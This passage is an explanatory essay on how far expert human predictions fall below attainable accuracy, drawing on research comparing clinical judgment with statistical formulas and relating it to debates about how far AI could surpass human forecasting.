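# Expert judgment against statistical models: how far human accuracy falls below what is attainable

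## What headroom means and how accuracy is measured

Parole boards predict which prisoners will reoffend, physicians predict which patients will fall ill, and employers predict which applicants will do a job well. They usually read a file, perhaps meet the person, and combine the information in their heads. A prediction made this way is called an expert judgment, or a clinical judgment in the older literature. Mechanical prediction instead applies the same explicit rule to every case, such as a points score, a regression equation or a machine-learning model. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and in 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate by asking which predicts better from the same data. Such a comparison shows which method is more accurate, but not how much more accurate predictions could be.

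Headroom is the distance between a person's accuracy and the best possible accuracy, and one dispute about advanced AI depends on how large it is. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), points out that a machine can vastly surpass people at a task only if there is ample room above the human level. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room but calls the question open. Scott Alexander asks the same question about forecasts of world events in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If the best human forecasters are already close to a limit, AI systems will level off at or slightly above them; otherwise, the systems will keep improving until they are far ahead. Alexander puts about 70% on the second outcome. Research on experts is relevant because it gives some idea of how far trained people fall short of the attainable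 accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Four levels of accuracy are easy to confuse. The lowest is usually that of the typical professional, the average among those who do the job. The best human, either one person with an outstanding record or a small team of such people, is more accurate. The best method tested is the formula, model or AI system that scored highest in an actual comparison, and on some tasks it is less accurate than the best human. Attainable accuracy, or the ceiling, is the best that any method could achieve from a stated set of information. Headroom is the difference between a person's accuracy and that ceiling, while the measured gap is the difference between the person's accuracy and that of the best alternative tested. A study in which a formula beats average clinicians may therefore provide little information about the best clinician's headroom.

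### Hit rate, validity, AUC and Brier score

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of predictions that turn out right. Recht (2025) gives an early example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board to compare his own points score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they thought a man unlikely to violate parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they thought a violation likely. Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each man had and used ten as the cutoff. His hit rates were 86% when he predicted no violation and 51% when he predicted one. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man, so the figures overstate the psychiatrists'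 relative accuracy if they gave that answer in the hard cases.

Hit rates also depend on how common the outcome is. If one in ten released prisoners reoffends, someone who predicts that none will is right 90% of the time, but the prediction doesn't help a parole board judge which prisoners are more likely to reoffend.

Validity is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose an interviewer ranks five new employees from first to fifth, and a year later their manager ranks the same five, in the same order, second, fourth, first, fifth and third. The correlation is 0.3. In six of the ten possible pairs, the person the interviewer preferred turned out better, compared with an average of five for guessing. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change validity, so an interviewer who rates everybody far too generously can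 have the same validity as one whose ratings are right on average.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, many studies report the AUC ("area under the curve"). *The ROC area under the curve (or mean ridit) as an effect-size* explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen case from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen case from the other. For example, two people who reoffended might have risk scores of 8 and 4, and two who did not might have scores of 5 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a reoffender with a non-reoffender, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

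The AUC does not change with the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome, so it is convenient for comparing studies but a poor guide to how a score will work in practice. For example, a cut-off might flag 60% of future reoffenders and 30% of everyone else. If half of all those released reoffend, two thirds of the people flagged will do so. If only a tenth reoffend, 18% of the people flagged will, even though the score and its AUC are the same.

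The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures the accuracy of predictions stated as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower is better, so headroom is the amount by which the score could still fall. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for the event and for its absence, so for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figure. All Brier scores below use the scale from 0 to 1.

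### Attainable accuracy depends on the information

Why any ceiling exists can be seen from a short piece of algebra, which follows Recht's treatment. Group together all cases whose recorded facts are identical. A rule that works only from those facts has to give every case in the group the same prediction, *p*. If a fraction *q* of the group goes on to have the outcome, the group's average Brier score is

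*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A better predictor could remove the error term (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when the prediction *p* equals the group's true rate *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the same whatever the prediction. Attainable accuracy is the accuracy reached by predicting the true rate for every group.

In a hypothetical group of 200 released prisoners, the files record only whether each person had an earlier conviction. Of the 100 without one, 10 reoffend; of the 100 with one, 40 do. The best possible predictions are therefore 10% and 40%, which give an average Brier score of 0.165, against 0.1875 for someone who knows only the overall rate of 25%. The best possible AUC is 0.70, counting ties as half. The best possible hit rate is 75%, which can be achieved by predicting that nobody will reoffend. Knowing about earlier convictions therefore improves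 the Brier score and AUC but not the hit rate. No person or model could do better using this fact alone. A second fact, such as age, might split each group into people of higher and lower risk, which would raise the best attainable accuracy.

A level of accuracy means little unless we know what information the predictor had. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that is right 55% of the time. That would be very good for predicting stock prices from past returns, but very poor for predicting the Earth's movements from the masses and positions of the sun and planets.

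In one experiment, researchers could estimate the best attainable accuracy. They paid people to type strings of eight heads and tails that were supposed to look like the tosses of a fair coin, then tried to predict the eighth entry from the first seven. Some prediction is possible because people are bad at imitating chance. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, where zero is perfect, and the best existing psychological model scored 0.2492. Because there are only 128 possible openings, the researchers could use nearly 22,000 strings to look up how often heads had followed each one. This "table lookup" scored 0.2441. The model had therefore covered about 0.3% of the distance from 0.25 to a perfect score, but 14% of the distance to the attainable score.

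In the same data, the best attainable score depends on what the table records. It was 0.2464 when the table recorded only the number of heads among the first seven entries, and 0.2478 when it recorded only entries four to seven. Adding information the researchers had not included, such as how fast each person typed, might have lowered the score further.

Parole files and medical records rarely allow the ceiling to be estimated by table lookup, which needs many cases for every combination of facts. A file with thirty entries may match no other file in the archive. Researchers then test the strongest algorithm they have instead, but, as Fudenberg and colleagues note, its accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable level, and the size of the gap is unknown. The ceiling can also be estimated statistically, but the result can depend heavily on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of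 Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tested several estimators on labelling emotions in text. For the same error rate, the paper's index of how close a classifier had come to the ceiling ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and argue that nobody can know whether the ceiling has been reached. They divide the error that is in principle removable into three parts, which come from a model that has not learned the true relationship, poorly chosen or measured predictors, and a poorly chosen or measured outcome. Any error that would remain after perfect learning and measurement is true randomness. Nobody can say how much of today's error is random in this sense, because nobody can list the measurements that future researchers will make. This argument seems right about prediction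 from everything that could ever be known. It is weaker against a ceiling for prediction from a fixed set of facts, which the coin-toss study estimated. Most comparisons between experts and formulas concern a fixed set of facts.

### From a measured gap to headroom

Suppose that professionals are right in 65% of cases and a formula in 75%, a measured gap of ten points. The professionals' headroom still depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 78%, their headroom is thirteen points and the formula has closed 77% of it, so even a far more capable mind could add only three points. If the ceiling is 95%, their headroom is thirty points and the formula has closed a third of it, so twenty points remain.

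Percentages of this sort also depend on the starting point. Fudenberg and colleagues define "completeness" as the share of the distance from a naive guess to the ceiling, not from human accuracy to the ceiling. If the naive guess is right half the time and the ceiling is 78%, the formula in the example is 89% complete, although it closed 77% of the headroom, and the professionals are 54% complete. Alexander finds the same problem in a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets on sports had an error only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's. That improvement was still half as large as the one gained by adding the two teams' records to a prediction based only on which team was playing at home.

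A measured gap can show that headroom is at least that large, but only if the formula uses no information that the professional lacked. Otherwise, part of the gap comes from having better facts rather than making better use of the same ones. In Meehl's version of the question, as Recht describes it, both sides therefore get the same data, which may include interviews and life histories. The professional can have extra information without undermining the inference. A doctor who has read the chart and also met the patient could have applied the formula to the chart alone, so if the formula is still more accurate, the doctor's headroom is at least as large as the gap.

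The expert and the model must also be predicting the same outcome. A formula fitted to rearrests within two years will probably beat a judge at predicting rearrests, but the judge may have been trying to prevent violence. Even a small change in wording matters. Yan and Rahal observe that predicting whether someone will have a child involves a different amount of randomness from predicting when they will have one.

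Finally, a rule has to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it, since a rule can fit old cases perfectly by memorising them. In the common ten-fold method, researchers divide the cases into ten parts, fit the rule on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that for a fitted theory, both the ceiling and the theory's own error need to be estimated on cases held out in this way. Ideally, the test cases should also come from a later period, because populations change. Recht cites medical risk assessments that stayed unaltered for decades although they had become ineffective within years.

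If these conditions are met and there are enough cases to rule out luck, a formula that beats an expert by ten points shows that the expert has at least ten points of headroom. An expert who ties with the formula or beats it may still have a lot of headroom, because both may be far less accurate than the facts allow.

### Why headroom can be small

A task can leave little headroom because it is so easy that people nearly master it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of tic-tac-toe, which a careful adult already plays about as well as anything can.

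A task can also be so unpredictable that nobody does well at it, which Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling. Their main example is the weather, where small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. By their account, large simulations of the atmosphere were good for a few days ahead, but after about ten days they did worse than the historical averages for the place. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) makes the general point by comparing *H*(*Y*), the uncertainty about an outcome before seeing any evidence, with *H*(*Y* | *I*), the uncertainty that remains given the information *I*. If the two are almost equal, the best possible forecast is hardly better than the base rate, whatever the method. Sport comes close to this because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Alexander calculates that prediction markets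 improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, whereas professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus, answering mostly geopolitical questions, beat the base rate by 0.13.

A low ceiling on prediction does not limit everything a capable mind might do. Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson objected that people cope with the weather more by preparing for whatever comes than by forecasting it, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball out of the places where its path becomes unpredictable.

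Poor human performance does not by itself show that there is headroom. If experts score barely above chance and formulas do only slightly better, the outcome may be nearly unpredictable from the recorded information, or that information may contain a pattern that neither the experts nor the formulas capture.

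## Three views of what the evidence shows

People who know the research disagree about how much of experts' error comes from poor use of the facts and how much from an unpredictable world. Some think professionals could be much more accurate than they are, while others think the world is too unpredictable for much improvement. A third group thinks experts are better than comparisons with formulas make them look. A person can hold more than one of these views, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman supplied arguments for all three.

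### Much accuracy is unused

The parole score that Ernest Burgess published in 1928 is early evidence that human judges predict less accurately than they could, and it impresses people mainly because it was so crude. Burgess counted 21 factors, including the prisoner's age, type of offence, previous offences and whether he had ever held a job. He relied on expert opinion about which factors were favourable and did not weight them or search the data for the ones that worked best, so there was little risk of overfitting the score to his own cases. The totals still separated the men sharply. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

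Accounts of the study differ. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, put the sample at 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and attribute the usual figure of 1,000 to a mistake in Meehl's book. They also count three psychiatrists rather than two. They report that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the score about men who would succeed on parole and much less accurate about men who would fail. In Recht's percentages, however, one psychiatrist matched the score on predicted violations.

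By 1954 Paul Meehl had collected about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In every one, Grove and Meehl report, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. (Meehl had originally credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie.) A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin shows how little information an equation could need. It compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus other test scores, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. For women the two were about equally accurate. For men the equation was better by 8% in predicted variance, the share of the variation in grades that a prediction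 accounts for.

The other study, which Wittman published in 1941, concerned electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale combined 30 items from the patient's history and psychiatric examination, with weights chosen by hand from earlier research. It correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff. Across all 343 patients, including those with intermediate outcomes, accuracy works out to roughly 81% for the scale and 45% for the staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of the patients, which would have inflated the staff's measured accuracy.

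Meehl's claim concerns only how information is combined, not whether it comes from tests, interviews or human observation. Many of Wittman's 30 items, for example, were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Meehl also restricted his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

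Some psychologists rejected applying group statistics to individuals. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of doing so. He is either certain to reoffend or certain to go straight, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. One revolver has live rounds in one of its six chambers, and the other has them in five. The odds plainly matter to the prisoner, even though he will play only once.

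Meehl took more seriously the objection that statistical tables miss exceptions a clinician would notice. In his example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, while any clinician would lower the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl agreed that human brains are good at noticing such exceptions, but he answered that a clinician who acts on them still produces a series of predictions, and anyone can count how many come true.

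An invented example shows why the count matters. A formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 patients and would be right about 75. A clinician reviews the cases, judges 20 to be broken-leg exceptions, and reverses the formula's answer in each. The clinician is right in seven of those cases and the formula in the other 13, so the number of correct predictions falls from 75 to 69. Reversing the formula's answers improves accuracy only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician singles out. Meehl thus leaves room for special insight but asks for a record of it. Recht goes further and argues that once both sides agree to judge predictions by their average success, statistical rules win almost by definition.

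These old results are relevant to more capable minds because they support an inference about methods that nobody had yet tried. Suppose a professional and a simple formula use the same information, and the formula is more accurate on new cases. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying skilled intuition, calls the professional's performance "certainly suboptimal". The best possible rule must be at least as accurate as the simple formula, since it could copy it, so the professional falls short of what is attainable by at least the measured gap. The best rule could also do things that adding up points cannot, such as giving some facts more weight than others or treating a fact as important only in combination with another. A strong method with enough cases to learn from should therefore beat the professionals by more than the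 simple formula did.

We cannot tell from this argument how far the ceiling lies above that bound. Grove and Meehl report that equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well, and that the best weights may not do much better. They mean this to reassure clinics that want to use a formula developed elsewhere. But if weights matter so little, a crude sum may already be close to the best weighted sum. Most further improvement would then have to come from interactions between facts, or from facts missing from the file.

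Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein add an argument in *Noise* (2021) that does not require comparing experts with a formula. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. If two parole officers read the same file and one puts the risk of reoffending at 20% and the other at 60%, they cannot both be right. Suppose that 40% of people with such files reoffend. Each officer's average Brier score is then 0.04 worse than it would be with a forecast of 40%. Averaging their two forecasts gives 40% and removes that extra error. Researchers can observe this disagreement without waiting to see whether the prisoner reoffends, and it is evidence that accuracy could improve even when the forecasts are right on average.

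In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala applies research on expertise to AI. Sotala takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That ability depends on prediction, because an agent has to learn, preferably from little data, which actions will achieve its goals. On Sotala's reading of the research, human experts make these predictions in two ways. They recognise familiar kinds of situation, and in unfamiliar ones they mentally simulate how the situation came about and what each possible action would lead to. Sotala argues that an AI system could improve on people at both.

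The 2016 preprint of Sotala's paper cites the superforecasters, the people with the most accurate records in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, as evidence that better simulation is useful. They had no special expertise on most questions, yet they forecast events 300 days away more accurately than other participants forecast events 100 days away. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits and that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurement, but people may still be far from those limits. The preprint's abstract concluded that the limits hardly constrain AI in practice. The later version's abstract omits that sentence and concludes only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The more cautious wording suits the argument better, because the existence of a limit doesn't show whether people are near it or far from it.

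### The world sets a low ceiling

Sotala was replying in part to Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher who had argued in 2016 that unpredictability limits intelligence. In a passage quoted in Sotala's preprint, Lawrence observes that uncertainty in forecasting a series of measurements builds up quickly the further ahead one looks, until the future is "too misty to compute". The computation needed to simulate a complicated system exactly grows exponentially, so every workable model leaves things out, and the resulting errors accumulate as the forecast runs forward. Past a certain horizon, more computing power does not help. Since good decisions depend on foreseeing their results, Lawrence concludes that intelligence probably has a limit.

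The returns from more precise measurements can fall quickly. If a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, it lasts about ten days. Halving the initial error adds one day. Extending the forecast to twenty days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise.

Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially, to argue that no amount of intelligence would remove the difficulty of prediction. They argue against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined a mind that knew the exact state of the universe and could calculate its whole future. They reply that even if the laws of nature are deterministic, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present does not yield approximate knowledge of its future. Every instrument has finite precision, every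 calculation has some numerical error, and there is always some quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms. These errors can grow until they affect things that people care about. Heninger and Johnson's imagined superintelligence has unlimited cognitive ability and computing power within the laws of physics, so any AI system that people could build would also be unable to predict whatever it could not.

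Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence can still help in chaotic systems. The statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the path is not, as average rainfall in July is easier to forecast than rain on a particular afternoon. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would also make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. This step is less secure than the rest of their argument because, although single neurons can behave chaotically, the authors leave open how much of that chaos reaches the brain as a whole.

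Some of the essay's readers replied that sensitivity to small causes also makes a system easier to steer, at least for someone who knows its state very precisely and can keep intervening. Another reader agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but considered how far it could surpass humans a separate question. This reader argued that an AI imitating ten trillion unusually clever people, each running at a hundred times human speed, could not foresee everything but would be far more capable than humanity.

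History may be unpredictable for a similar reason. Kahneman and Klein discuss the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' failure to the task. They point out that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been female, and that the twentieth century would then have been very different, though nobody can say how. Even a brilliant analyst in 1870 could not have known the sex of three people who had not yet been conceived.

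The thought experiment is persuasive about forecasts over many decades, but less so about events in the next few months, when the leaders are in office and their armies are already in place. The comparison with newspaper readers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Experts and novices would do equally badly if the task were impossible, but they might also do equally badly if neither group had found a good method.

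Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study of prediction markets, argues from its data that the ceiling on accuracy is low. The markets' advantage over simple models was 3% for sports and 6% for films' box-office takings. According to Alexander, Reeves's position is that the simple models may already have been close to the best anyone can do, and that most of the remaining error may be irreducible. The researchers foresaw the objection that American football leagues arrange for close contests, so they looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. In these games, about 37% of the total, the markets' advantage was still small.

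Alexander is more impressed by how much information the simple models already had. The film model used the number of screens showing each film and the volume of internet searches for it, which is enough to tell an obscure independent film from a Disney blockbuster. A modest gain by markets over that model suggests that the easiest facts provide most of the predictive value. It does not show that skill counts for little, because the markets had to improve on a model that already included those facts.

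In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the low-ceiling view, arguing that on some tasks most of the remaining error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Recent contests between AI systems and top forecasters have begun to test this prediction. A small but reliable lead for AI would refute it only if such a lead counts as meaningful.

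According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of an interview with Kapoor, their scepticism stems from his doctoral research at Princeton on AI's limited ability to predict social outcomes. He and Narayanan found major methodological errors in published models for predicting civil wars, and later in other fields that had misapplied machine learning. Such errors can make an outcome look more predictable than it is, so a reader who took the models' published accuracy at face value would overestimate how much human accuracy could improve.

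### The comparisons understate experts

In 1958 the psychologist Robert Holt objected that Meehl had made an unequal comparison. Before anyone combines the facts into a prediction, somebody has to study what the outcome demands of people, decide which facts bear on it, gather them well, and test the method on a first group of cases. The makers of formulas often did this, while the clinicians often had to predict things they had never studied, such as college grades, from whatever data the researchers gave them. Holt called this naive clinical prediction. He wanted to see sophisticated clinical prediction, in which clinicians prepare as thoroughly as the statisticians and then use judgment for the final step.

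If Holt is right, a clinician who predicts less accurately than a statistical model shows only how well unprepared people perform, and better preparation would close part of the apparent gap between human and attainable accuracy. Grove and Meehl agree that discovering and recording useful facts takes skilled people, but they deny that this settles the matter, because someone still has to combine those facts. When an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school has to choose which prediction to follow.

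They also reject the objection that a clinician's job is to change behaviour, not to forecast it, because choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely. To clinicians who claim to be better than those in the studies, they offer a rough hypothetical example in which 20 studies test five clinicians each and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula. A clinician would need a record of past predictions to show that he or she was one of these exceptions. Even the exceptions might have been lucky, since nobody had tested them again on new cases.

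Klein studied expertise by observing people who were good at their work. In 1986 he and two colleagues asked how fire commanders make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one action, not the two the researchers had expected them to weigh. A commander recognised the fire as a familiar type, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out in that building. If he foresaw a problem, he altered the plan, and he moved on to another only if he couldn't fix it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

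In one of his cases, which Sotala retells, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, yet strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and almost at once the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, and only later, in an interview, identified how the fire had differed from what he expected.

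Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter took them through particular incidents in detail and drew out a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula built from that literature would have missed the unpublished signs and might have counted some signs in the wrong direction.

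Cases like these show that experts can know things that nobody has written down. They are weaker evidence about how accurate experts are, because researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion and compare them with less able practitioners. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that Meehl's standard, the best use anyone could make of the same information, is more demanding. An experienced clinician can be much more accurate than a novice but still less accurate than an equation.

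In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and found that experienced people did well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. They did poorly as clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, admissions officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Most of the people making the judgments in the studies that Meehl reviewed were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes included academic success and reoffending. Meehl's evidence therefore came largely from occupations where experts do worst, and livestock judges or test pilots might not lose to a formula by the same margin.

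Kahneman and Klein began their 2009 article expecting to disagree and ended with a common account of this difference. People develop trustworthy intuition only if their environment contains stable cues to what will happen and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A building about to collapse probably gives some early sign, and a commander who has been to many fires can learn it. A share price offers much weaker cues, since investors will already have acted on any useful public information. Cues can be useful without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands but profit over time because they recognise favourable bets.

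Sotala's preprint explains that intelligence analysts can lack feedback, because each task may be unlike the last and they may never learn whether their assessment was right. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

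The same person can meet these conditions in one part of a job and not in another. Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both the experts who perform well and those who perform badly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature more successfully than hail. Experts cannot reliably tell from how sure they feel which of their judgments to trust. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident when he judged the next candidate.

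These conditions explain where experts should be good, but meeting them does not bring experts close to the best attainable performance. An environment with stable cues and quick feedback also suits a statistical model or an AI system, if someone records the cues. After researchers wrote down the signs that the hospital nurses relied on, the signs were used to train other nurses, and they could equally have been used in a formula. Chess masters are among Shanteau's successes and have practised under almost ideal conditions, yet computers now play much better than they do. Alexander notes that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn would have been enough to restore the human lead. Computers can now give the best players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns.

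### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is about how large the gap is between professionals and formulas when both have the same facts, and what causes it. A gap of a few points would support the view that accuracy has a low ceiling, although it could also mean that the formulas were weak. If professionals lose mainly because they are inconsistent, a simple rule or an average of several opinions may recover most of the lost accuracy. If they lose because they miss complicated patterns, stronger methods should continue to widen the gap, as the lower-bound argument implies.

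Holt's and Klein's case depends on how much doctors, judges and other professionals know that is not in the file, and on whether that knowledge improves their decisions or leads them to see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. For world events, the dispute is over whether training, selection and better tools can keep raising accuracy, and whether AI systems will level off near the accuracy of the best human forecasters or surpass it. In all these cases, the predictability of the outcome limits accuracy, and there is no reason to expect the same limit for a parolee's behavior over the next two years, an infant's infection and an election.

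## How large the gap is when people and formulas see the same facts

In Paul Meehl's 20 studies, formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians, but counting wins and ties does not measure how large the gap is. Later researchers estimated its size by meta-analysis, which puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them. Their estimates vary with the subject and with how strictly they corrected for overfitting.

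### An average gap of about eight points

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared people's accuracy with a mechanical method's. Many of the studies made several comparisons, and Grove and Meehl had earlier counted 617 in all. The 2000 analysis reduced each study to a single effect size, the mechanical method's accuracy minus the people's on a transformed scale, so that studies with many comparisons would not outweigh those with one. By this measure, 47% of the studies clearly favoured the mechanical method, 48% showed the two about equal, and 6% clearly favoured people. In other analyses of the same studies, as few as 33% favoured the mechanical method and as many as 16% favoured people.

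The mean effect was 0.086. By the paper's own conversion, an effect of 0.1 corresponds to nine or ten points of hit rate, so the average advantage is about eight points. Some later summaries equate 0.1 with only five points, probably because of a difference in how hit rates are transformed. A standard way to put hit rates on an even scale is to take the arcsine of the square root. Moving from 50% to 60% then adds 0.10, which fits the paper's conversion. A common variant doubles the result, so 0.10 corresponds to five points.

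In about half of the studies the two methods tied or nearly tied, and in most of the rest the formula was well ahead, so the average of eight points does not describe the typical study. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature, such as subject or type of clinician, in the eight studies favouring clinicians and found none. They attributed those results to chance and to the extra information some of the clinicians had.

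Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction kept its advantage regardless of the judges' profession or experience, which suggests that lack of practice alone does not explain why experts did worse. People also did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview, even though an interview should give a perceptive clinician the best chance to notice something that a form would miss. The studies being compared differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that the interviews themselves caused the worse performance.

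Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second broad meta-analysis in 2006. It is often quoted as finding statistical prediction 13% more accurate overall, for example in Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, but that figure comes from the 48 effect sizes in the strictest selection of studies. The gap also varied with what was predicted, where the data came from, the kind of formula, and how much information the people and the formulas were given.

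### Hiring and university admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) was stricter about comparing people and formulas on the same facts. It included a study only if people and a formula had predicted the same outcome from the same applicant data, such as test scores, interviews and exercises that simulate the job. The experts had every fact the formula used, and in many cases they had more. They were also familiar with the jobs and organisations. The paper covered 25 samples from 17 studies, and in the raw figures the formula had higher validity in 24 of the 25 samples.

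Raw figures overstate a regression equation's accuracy when researchers test it on the same people they used to fit it. In one sample of only 35 employees, an equation's predictions of job performance had a validity of 0.78, compared with 0.35 for the assessors' predictions. No other equation in the job-performance studies had a validity above 0.62, and much of the 0.78 is probably due to overfitting.

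Kuncel and colleagues therefore corrected the fitted equations in two ways. One correction estimates the validity of the best weights for the whole population of applicants. The other, which is stricter, estimates the validity of the original sample's weights when an employer applies them to new applicants. The researchers treat the two estimates as upper and lower bounds, since an employer who keeps records can improve the weights over time. The table gives the average validities.

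| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, best weights | Formula, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

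The strictest correction removes the formula's advantage for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades. Neither tie is strong evidence that people predicted as accurately as the data allowed. Four of the five samples on advancement used fitted equations, which lose accuracy under the correction. The fifth used an equally weighted average of the scores, which needed no correction and had a validity of 0.37, compared with 0.23 for the experts.

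The other tie, on academic outcomes, depends heavily on one sample of 38 students. The outcomes were faculty evaluations, performance in comprehensive exams and completion of a degree. In that sample, faculty ratings had a validity of 0.74 against 0.54 for the formula, the only one of the 25 comparisons in which people did better. Without that sample, the uncorrected averages would be 0.38 for people and 0.47 for formulas.

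Overfitting cannot explain the whole gap. In eight of the 25 samples, the formula just added or averaged each applicant's scores with equal weights. Such a formula has no fitted weights that could match one sample by chance, but it still beat the experts in all eight samples, by an average of 0.11 in validity. Some of these samples came from the same study, so they are not eight independent tests.

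### What "50% better" means

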